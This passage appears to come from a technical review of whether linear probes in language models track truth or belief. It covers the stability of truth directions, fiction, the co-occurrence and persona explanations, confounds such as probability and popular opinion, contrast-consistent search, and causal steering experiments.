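In the first version, invented claims moved the boundary much further than fiction did, and Dies and colleagues concluded that familiarity keeps a model's truth judgements stable. The revised figures for probes offer little support for that conclusion. The 32.7% figure fell to 4.1%, fiction now has the larger effect for cities, and meaningless vectors have about as much effect as invented claims about medicines or words. Relabelling invented claims also led the probe to accept true statements it had previously rejected, and these gains were larger than the losses (3.5%, 5.9% and 10.9% for the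 three subjects).

The size of the shift also depends on the probe. Relabelling the random vectors made the difference-of-averages probe stop classifying as true 32% of the true statements about cities and 73% of those about word meanings. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe's reliance on the average activation of each group.

The first version of the paper also reports a test of models' answers, in which 100 invented statements came before a question about a real city. Without them, models called 61% of the true city statements true. After the invented statements, they stopped calling 36% of all the true city statements true, which reversed more than half of their correct answers. The figure was 26% after 100 fictional statements. In the revised version, invented statements again often had the largest effect on answers. This is better evidence that unfamiliar claims make a model's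 judgments of truth less stable, though a long run of invented statements may also just make "neither true nor false" seem a more suitable reply.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) interpret "neither" as suspended judgement and use three-way probes to study how firmly models hold their answers. They pair each statement P that the probe classifies as true with every other statement x that it doesn't classify as false, and apply a probe to "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these pairings in which P's probability of being true stays above a threshold. In the median model, stability averaged 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines.

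Among statements with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenges in conversation in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. So the probe's output predicts something about behaviour that a single probability doesn't. But the measure pools "true" and "neither" statements as possible values of x, so it doesn't test whether "neither" corresponds to suspended judgement.

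### Fiction as a hard case

The work on five kinds of truth showed that probes trained on other kinds also separate correct from incorrect claims about fiction. Such probes would therefore presumably classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, even though people who say it don't believe that Frodo existed.

Researchers disagree about how to label statements about fiction. Ying and colleagues count "Peter Pan can fly" as true, while Dies and colleagues count fictional claims as neither true nor false. *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* sets out Bertrand Russell's analysis, on which "Sherlock Holmes is smart" is false because it asserts that Holmes exists.

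If a model believed everything it represents as true, then representing a sentence about Frodo as true would mean believing in hobbits. One reply is that the sentence implicitly begins with "In the story". With those words added, it is true, and people who know the book believe it. The probe would then be right to classify the sentence as true, and the example would not count against inferring that a model believes what it represents as true.

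Some evidence fits the view that language models treat fictional claims as true within their stories. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that decode facts about the situation in a text, such as whether a chest in a story is empty, so models can keep track of what is true within a story. In the first version of their study, Dies and colleagues also found that the activations for fictional statements formed a cluster well away from those for factual ones. A model could thus represent a claim as correct along one direction and as fictional along others. The prompt may also encourage a model to treat a fictional claim as true within its story, since Ying and colleagues presented each one as the answer to "Please tell me a fact".

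But a model may not store "in the story" as part of its representation of a claim. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, studied prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. Their representations of the colours did not indicate which was Anna's belief and which was real, and the models selected between them only when they processed the question. If fiction works similarly, the activation at the end of the Frodo sentence could record that the claim is correct without recording whether that means correct about the world or about a book.

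Asking a model different questions about the same sentence could test this. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) asks models both "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?", on the assumption that the answers should match. For the sentence about Frodo, however, a model could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. If the model treats the original sentence as a claim about the story, a truth probe should also classify "Frodo was a real person" as false.

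The reply also has a drawback, because it changes what the probe measures from truth about the world to correctness in whatever setting a sentence belongs to. For "Paris is in France", the two are the same. But "Athena was born from the head of Zeus" is part of a story for a modern reader and was a religious belief for many ancient Greeks. If a probe puts this sentence on the true side, that doesn't show whether the model's attitude resembles the modern reader's, the ancient Greeks', or neither.

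## Why would a text predictor come to separate true from false?

During pretraining, the main stage of its training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels the text as true or false. Some of it is false, and to predict it well, the model must give a falsehood a high probability wherever people are likely to write one. So it isn't obvious why a model should compute anything that corresponds to whether a statement is true.

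A text predictor may come to separate true from false because correct answers follow rules, which makes them easier to predict than mistakes, which vary. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, while smaller models didn't favor it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of these sizes didn't favor the correct solution either, although they did slightly for one false rule of a different kind. The models were tiny, and Krestnikov measured only their predictions, not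 their activations. Ease of prediction seems to give truth a mild advantage at most, and usually none over systematic falsehoods.

### False claims that appear together

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a different reason, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

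Suppose that 90% of documents are careful, with 1% of their claims false, and 10% are careless, with 40% false. The chance that a randomly chosen document's first claim is false is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049

If that claim does turn out to be false, the chance that the document is careless rises from 10% to 0.04/0.049, or about 82%. The chance that the next claim is also false is then

0.82 × 0.4 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.33

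So one false sentence raises the chance of another from about 5% to 33%. If the next sentence begins "The city of Rome is in", a model that has learned these probabilities should lower the probability of "Italy" from about 95% to 67%.

To test whether falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 112,276 mentions of events, labelled according to whether the text presents the event as having happened. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but they come from Wikipedia (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *MAVEN*, 2020). Of the 71,274 mentions that Ravfogel and colleagues used, 2.09% are labelled "certainly false". In 0.09% of pairs of mentions from the same document, both have this label, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. So if one mention is labelled "certainly false", the chance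 that another from the same document is too rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

However, these labels don't identify false statements. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a driver "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" counts as certainly false because it didn't happen, but the sentence may well be true. Annotators also judged each event from the text alone. The figures therefore show that mentions of things that didn't happen cluster in documents. False claims plausibly cluster too, but this is only indirect evidence that they do.

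### Training data with no clues in the wording

In real text, false claims may differ from true ones in style or topic, and a model could learn those differences instead. Ravfogel and colleagues removed such differences by generating four-token sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. A proportion ρ of the sequences are true, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In the rest, such as "France Cairo Japan Lima", both attributes are random. "True" here means only that each attribute is the one that usually follows its subject in the training data.

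A model that has memorised the correct pairs can use "France Cairo" as a warning not to expect "Tokyo" after "Japan". When there are many possible attributes, this reduces the average cost of predicting the last token by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on such data, with 512 subjects and 99% of sequences true. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first pair. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false first pair.

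### How the network compares two answers

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in an even simpler version, where the attention head always averages over all the tokens so far. Each word has one coordinate that marks it as an input and another that promotes it as a prediction. Training produces roughly these contributions:

France → −input(France) + predict(Paris)

Paris → +input(France) − predict(Paris)

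For "France Paris", the two contributions cancel. For "France Cairo", they leave four terms:

−input(France) + predict(Paris) + input(Egypt) − predict(Cairo)

The leftover terms make the activation longer. Suppose every contribution has size 1. The activation over the second token includes one component for the token itself and one for its position, so its length for the true pair is √2, or 1.41. The false pair adds four leftover terms, each halved by averaging over two tokens, so the length is √(2 + 4 × 0.25) = √3, or 1.73.

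The model then applies normalisation, a standard step that rescales every activation to the same length. Dividing each activation by its original length shrinks the position component from 1 to 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one, so a linear probe can separate them using that component alone. Before normalisation, this component is 1 for both, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones in general.

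The same rescaling makes the model less confident about the next answer after a false pair. When the model reaches "Japan", the leftover predict(Paris) also competes with "Tokyo", whereas in a true sequence predict(Paris) has cancelled out.

This mechanism compares the stated attribute with the expected one, so it is the kind of mismatch signal that might explain the results for sums. The toy data contain no negation, so they can't show whether training would also produce a signal that handles "not" correctly.

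Clustered falsehoods may not be necessary for the separation. With attention fixed, it appeared even when every training sequence was true, as a by-product of how the model recalls facts. When the model could learn where to attend, it learned not to attend to the first pair, and no separation appeared. Making one training sequence in a thousand false was enough to restore the separation. So in this setting, occasional falsehoods matter because they make earlier claims useful for prediction.

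### From the toy model to pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers with two to nine layers on pairs of English sentences, such as claims about where people worked. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false. The models again memorised the facts before they developed a truth signal. But each model saw only one type of fact, so this experiment doesn't explain why a probe trained on statements about sums also works on statements about cities. The hypothesis suggests a reason. If false claims about different subjects appear in the same documents, one shared signal is more useful than a separate signal for each subject.

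Llama-3-8B, which had ordinary pretraining, also responds to earlier falsehoods. When completing sentences about which language someone speaks, it gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that just continues any pattern in its prompt would do the same.

Ravfogel and colleagues studied the order of learning in a larger model by testing saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They measured how often each version completed facts correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true or false.

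| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the two measures rise together instead of in separate phases, perhaps because training keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation between true and false statements there. The separation builds up gradually over many layers, so the toy mechanism shows one way a truth signal could arise, but probably not how it arises in Pythia.

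Later work suggests that learning is even less orderly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo3, a recent open model. They gave each version labelled examples of obviously true and false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Throughout pretraining, the model switched repeatedly between answering according to what is true and what sounds true. Wen and colleagues looked only at answers, so the model may have had a stable truth signal that it didn't always use.

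### Truthful and untruthful sources

An earlier paper, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), suggests that truthful writers, whether people or organisations, share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could group these writers into a "truthful persona" and use it to predict what they would write about other subjects.

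Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA. A probe that read only the question predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%. Human raters judged 58% of Alpaca's answers to unrelated questions truthful after it was fine-tuned on truthful answers, up from 32%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help. However, they note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have partly learned to reject a question's assumptions.

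They also built an artificial world of arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. Each equation began with the name of its author. In one version, some authors used the true meanings for almost every operator and others almost never did. In the other version, each author was truthful about different operators. Probes that detected whether the model was about to answer truthfully generalized more reliably to new operators in the first version, where truthful authors formed a group.

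In a related experiment with grouped authors, other probes could decode both the true and the false answer just before the model responded, regardless of the author. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the author.

The two explanations overlap, since Ravfogel and colleagues present theirs as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. They differ mainly in what the model needs to detect a falsehood. In the artificial arithmetic, the author's name is enough, even before the author has claimed anything. In the co-occurrence toy model, which has no names or differences in style, the model can detect a false claim only by comparing it with a fact it has memorised.

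### A false sum on its own

Suppose a model receives only "37 + 15 = 54." The co-occurrence explanation predicts that the sum will fall on the false side if the model can work out 52, or at least tell that 54 is wrong. The model needs no earlier text, because the signal helps it predict what comes after the sum. If the model has no information about the answer, it should not separate this sum from true ones.

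If the persona is based on names or style, the wrong sum should fall near the boundary, because the correct version, "37 + 15 = 52.", looks just as formal. If the persona includes agreement with facts, the wrong sum could fall on the false side, but the model would then have to check it, as in the co-occurrence explanation. Joshi and colleagues also define untruthful text as plausible misinformation rather than blatant errors. Someone who writes a wrong sum may be a careless pupil, who isn't especially likely to believe in conspiracies.

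In Llama-3.1-8B, true and false sums separated even when presented in isolation, along a direction that also worked for statements about cities. This counts against a persona based only on style and fits the co-occurrence explanation better. Under that explanation, different kinds of falsehood should share a direction to the extent that they appear in the same documents. If wrong sums mostly appear near other wrong sums, part of their signal should be specific to arithmetic.

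### A verdict on the statement or on its source

In both explanations, the signal is useful because it indicates what kind of text the model is processing. In the one-layer toy model with learned attention, true and false sequences separate much better at the second subject than at the first attribute. At the second subject, the model has not yet seen a claim about it, so the probe can only be detecting whether the sequence is reliable. In most runs of a three-layer version, a signal for whether the first claim is true appears at the first attribute, and the next layer copies it to the second subject, where it indicates whether the whole sequence is reliable.

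A truth probe might therefore show that a text comes from an unreliable source, not that the model rejects a particular statement. Even in the co-occurrence explanation, the model needs a stored fact to detect the first falsehood.

One way to distinguish these readings is to put a true statement after several false ones. The true statement should fall on the false side if the signal is about the source, but not if it is about the statement itself. The evidence is mixed. Wrong example answers in the prompt hardly affected Bao and colleagues' probes, which favours a signal about the statement. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even context irrelevant to a sentence's truth noticeably shifts the sentence's position along truth directions.

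Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found larger shifts in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes/no answers to general factual questions, including some that followed an instruction to give opposite answers, so that the probe wouldn't just track what the model was about to say. They then replayed existing conversations in which an AI discusses its own consciousness or promotes the spiritual power of chakras. Answers about the conversation's topic that had scored as non-factual now scored as factual, and vice versa. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the role. The scores changed much less after science fiction stories.

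These results support the idea that the signal depends on who is speaking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-playing, not as changes in belief. But the scores for general science questions barely changed, and they should have shifted too if the probe had detected only that the speaker was unreliable. The probe seems to track something more specific, such as what the current speaker would assert about the topic, which makes it harder to say whose belief the probe is measuring.

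## Could the separation track something other than truth?

A probe could detect properties other than truth, and what the current speaker would assert is only one of them. True statements are also more probable as text, closer to what most people think, and often more familiar in their wording. To test these explanations, researchers need statements that are true but lack the other property, or false but have it.

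### Probable text

The probability of a whole statement is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely the logarithm of this probability, as computed by LLaMA-2-70B, correlates with truth:

| Statements | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | −0.89 |

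The model predicts much the same final word with or without "not", so the correlation between truth and probability reverses in negated statements. A probe that detected only probability would therefore misclassify most of them.

Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using 10,000 passages generated by LLaMA-13B that each ended with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. The probe did well on statements about Spanish words but scored below chance on other sets, especially those in which true statements are less probable than false ones. By contrast, training on negated city statements also improved accuracy on negated Spanish statements, where a detector of probable text would fail badly. So the models represent something relevant to truth besides probability.

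A probe could still rely partly on probability, and the early ones may have. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on activations for statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. The network labelled 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the language model. They argued that it was more reliable than sentence probability, which also depends on a sentence's length and on how common its words are. But many of their false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

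Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results and then wrote falsehoods that the model found as plausible as the truth. They measured plausibility by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. For each true statement, Servedio and colleagues listed every other value that could fill the slot, such as every other country. They kept the statement only if it was among the most probable 10% of candidates, a sign that the model knew the fact. They then drew the false version from candidates whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one. The false statements were often more probable than the true ones.

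In Llama-2-7B, a classifier trained on the original statements got 74% of the new ones right, and one trained on the new statements got 77%. Accuracy on the original set was 83%. For cities, accuracy hardly fell. For animals, the accuracy of the classifier trained on the original statements fell from 78% to 58%, though that test had only 116 statements. Absurd falsehoods probably inflated some of the early scores, but the statements' probability can't explain most of the separation.

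Servedio and colleagues got much worse results from text the models had written themselves. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, kept the questions that a model got right about half the time, and trained classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones. Average accuracy was only 56% to 59%. Their choice of questions partly explains this, because a model that is right half the time may have no settled view for a classifier to find.

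*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests another reason why truth probes do poorly on models' own answers. The probes may detect what the model takes to be true as it answers, which is sometimes false. In the paper's experiments, probe scores predicted when models would take back their answers. This is consistent with the probes detecting something like belief, although uncertainty about an answer could produce the same result.

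### What most people believe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracies across three late layers:

| Trained on | Tested on | Science | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on other topics | Affirmative statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
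| Affirmative statements on other topics | Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Affirmative statements on all topics, plus negated ones on one other topic | Negated statements | 53–60% | 57–63% |

In the second row, five of the six classifiers did worse than chance. As Bürger and colleagues point out, Azaria and Mitchell had trained only on affirmative statements, and the polarity-sensitive direction explains why such a classifier would reverse on negated ones. The third row is more surprising, because those classifiers were trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on some negated statements. But the training set for the science test had only 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so a classifier could fit it well even if it handled the negated ones badly.

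Better training data can fix the problem with "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's broader objection is harder to meet. Researchers can label only uncontroversial statements with confidence, which excludes claims like "France is hexagonal" or a prediction about what a $15 minimum wage would do to unemployment. On the statements that remain, a probe could score just as well by detecting any of these properties:

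- true and easy to verify online
- true and commonly believed
- true or asserted in textbooks
- accepted by the scientific community
- believed by some particular person

Mistakes in the labels can even make a detector of some other property score higher than a detector of truth. Azaria and Mitchell's science statements include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely accepted but not clearly true. If 10 of 1,000 labels follow a popular error, a perfect detector of popular opinion would score 100% and a perfect detector of truth 99%.

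Researchers who find truth directions largely accept that these directions may track something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark say they do not try to distinguish true statements from ones that are uncontroversial or that educated people believe. Bao and colleagues think their probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

Old scientific errors provide a partial test of whether the separation tracks what people have believed rather than what is true, because many people once believed them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares three kinds of statement about topics that historical figures knew: truths that would have seemed true at the time; falsehoods that were once accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves"; and falsehoods that would have seemed false even then. In Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe gave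 them average scores of 0.41, −1.10 and −0.97, respectively, so falsehoods that people once believed scored no higher than other falsehoods. Truths that people of the time would have rejected scored about as high as those they would have accepted (the difference was not statistically significant).

A second probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95% accuracy, along a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model may therefore represent what people used to believe separately from what is true. However, another language model wrote the statements, with a different prompt for each kind, so the second probe may have detected a difference in style instead.

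This is good evidence that truth probes don't simply detect whether a claim has ever been popular. They could still be detecting current opinion, because today's textbooks also reject the aether. A stricter test would use errors that most people still make, as TruthfulQA does. Probes trained on TruthfulQA sort its answers fairly well, so models have some information that distinguishes truth from popular error. But probes trained on other datasets transfer poorly to it, which suggests that they may rely on popularity.

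Even testing a model on misconceptions can't show whether the separation tracks truth or expert opinion, because researchers take their labels from experts. To tell the two apart, they would need claims on which experts are wrong and the model is right, and another way to establish who was right. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found doesn't meet these requirements, because the correct answers to their questions were already on record.

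### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels cause the problem, one solution is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions and turns each into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It records the model's activation for each text. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, since otherwise a probe could just detect which word came last. Finally, it looks for a linear probe p that makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

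loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty. Without it, a probe could reach zero loss by always giving 0.5. With both terms, that probe has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.

The loss rewards extreme answers, so, as Levinstein and Herrmann note, the probe's output can't measure how confident the model is. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

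Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS could find correct answers that the model had stopped giving.

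### Why other features satisfy the same test

The loss measures only whether a probe gives confident, opposite answers to the two halves of each pair. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe reproduces that division with zero loss.

Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and each text ends with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". One probe detects the right answer. Another ignores the review, answering "positive" after "Banana" and "negative" after "Shed". The table gives each probe's output for the "positive" text and then for the "negative" text:

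| Review | Last word | Truth probe | Word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Positive | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Negative | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero in every row, although the word probe is right only half the time. A probe that tracked popular opinion would also pass the test, since people who accept a statement generally reject its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann add that requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some rival properties but not come close to isolating truth.

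The proof shows that such probes exist but leaves open whether CCS will find them. A linear probe can work like the word probe only if the model's activations encode the combination of answer and last word along some direction. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran the experiment on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. CCS and two simpler methods classified the reviews well without the random words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to 50%. The simpler methods then mostly sorted the texts by their last word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

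Prompts in real datasets don't end in an arbitrary word like "Banana", so the next experiment added a character's opinion to each prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may detect only whether the proposed answer repeats the word she used, not her opinion itself.

A third experiment avoids that problem by never stating the opinion. The prompt asked for the topic of a text and included examples in which Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. They were still fairly accurate on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

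In all these experiments, a probe trained with labels still worked well. The activations contained information about the right answer, but nothing in a search without labels favored it over a more prominent feature. One of the simpler methods runs principal component analysis on the difference between the two activations in each pair and ignores logical consistency. It made much the same predictions as CCS, which suggests that consistency contributes little to CCS's success.

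A high score can also be weak evidence that a method works. Linear probes with random weights and no training averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring lets a probe's "true" and "false" labels be swapped when that raises its accuracy. CCS reached about 95% in some of the same settings, but its improvement should be measured from that 75% rather than from 50%.

How often CCS finds truth seems to depend on the model and the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to plain sentences and their negations in LLaMA-30B and got accuracies between 50% and 57%. At one layer, their probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's average representation should prevent a linear probe from doing this, but the probe they report had a hidden layer and could use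 other differences between the groups. Marks and Tegmark's linear CCS probes, trained on pairs of city statements in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, transferred about as well as probes trained with labels. Truth may have been the most prominent feature in those matched pairs.

Burns has suggested that a model contains few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model predicts internet text better if it represents what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. Adding further logical conditions would exclude features that track random words but might not exclude those that track the beliefs of a well-simulated person.

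### Familiar wording

Another possibility is that true and false statements separate only when they resemble sentences from the training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from four families. They changed the form of statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, inserting negations, translating them into French and Spanish, or putting them in the word order of Yoda from Star Wars. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered statements were. For one model family with public training data, they confirmed that perplexity closely follows how rarely a statement's phrases appear in that data.

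Unlike most transfer tests, this one used a new probe for each altered version, so a low score means the separation itself has weakened, not just that an old probe no longer fits.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 for simple statements in their original form and fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as a slope, with 0 meaning no loss. The slope was −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a small neural network and −0.64 for asking the model whether the statement was true. The AUROC also fell on exam questions, and restricting these to questions the model answered correctly didn't reduce the decline (−0.67, against −0.53 for the full set).

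| Change to the statements | Effect on perplexity | Effect on separation |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, stray punctuation, Yoda's word order | rises | falls roughly in proportion |
| Translation | no measurable rise | falls more sharply |
| Negation | no rise | none |

The results for negation help to explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed. A probe trained on negated statements separates true ones from false ones as well as a probe trained on affirmative statements does with affirmative ones, so the problem was in the classifiers, not the model's representations. The poor results on translated statements are harder to explain, because translation should have had little effect if unfamiliar text were the only problem. The model may store some facts in a form tied to English, or the translation program may have introduced errors.

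Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. A milder explanation also fits most of the results. A typo can damage the word that makes a statement true, and putting a statement in Yoda's word order changes its last word, where the probe reads the activation. The model may then fail to identify the claim, as a person might misread a garbled sentence about a fact they know.

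The results for larger models support some caution. With the neural-network probe, the decline was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B (−1.53) and shallowest in the small Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). But when Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly, the larger ones were slightly more robust. The 70B model may have stored the information in a form the probe had trouble learning, since its activations have twice as many dimensions as the 8B model's. Ordinary paraphrases would be a fairer test than typos, but Haller and colleagues note that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are worded unusually enough.

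### Controls for a convincing study

To show that a probe detects what a model takes to be true, a study should first establish what the model would say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does this by asking each question five times, with no incentive to lie, and looking for a consistent answer. It then discards questions that the model gets wrong, because it looks for knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role. A study of belief should keep those questions, because a detector of the model's beliefs should accept a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, while a detector of truth should reject it.

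The remaining controls deal with the rival explanations:

- Match true and false statements for probability, or include sets in which the true statements are less probable.
- Include widespread misconceptions and surprising truths, with labels from specialists, and report the results for them separately.
- Leave whole subjects and sentence forms out of training, and test the probe on paraphrases written by people.
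- Add an irrelevant word or someone's opinion to the prompt and check that the probe doesn't follow it.
- Compare the probe with one that has random weights and with a classifier that reads only the words.

A probe could pass all of these tests and still not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe's output may likewise be accurate without matching anything the model uses, so researchers also need to alter the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

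## Does the model use the separation when it answers?

Information that a probe can decode from a model's activations may not affect what the model writes, so researchers test whether it does by changing the activations while the model runs.

### How information can be present but unused

A model chooses between "TRUE" and "FALSE" by scoring its final activation with a fixed set of weights for each word. Subtracting the "FALSE" weights from the "TRUE" weights gives a direction, u, and "TRUE" scores higher when the activation has a positive component along u. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the first was 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and u was (0, 1). A probe that read the first coordinate would always be right, but changing that coordinate would never change the answer. Computations in earlier layers can be insensitive to a direction in the same way.

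Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model questions about real and invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The difference between the average activations for invented and real things also separated the two kinds perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse to answer less often, not more. In a second experiment, on output formatting, a single direction both detected the model's behaviour and controlled it. So a direction that detects something well may or may not affect what the model does, and researchers have to test each case.

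The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists useful controls for such tests: matched statements with reversed labels, paraphrases, and shifts of the same size in random directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a comparison between the correct answer and random words, because a shift might disturb all of the model's predictions.

### Making a model call false statements true

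Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two labelled statements about Spanish words, one true and one false, followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They then shifted the activations at the new statement's last word and full stop along a probe's direction. They scaled the shift to give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. None of the probes had been trained on Spanish words.

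To measure the effect, they took the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Call this average PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones, and PD⁻* for false ones after the shift. The normalised indirect effect is

(PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

If PD⁻ is −0.8, PD⁺ is 0.8 and PD⁻* is 0.4, the effect is

(0.4 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.2/1.6 = 0.75

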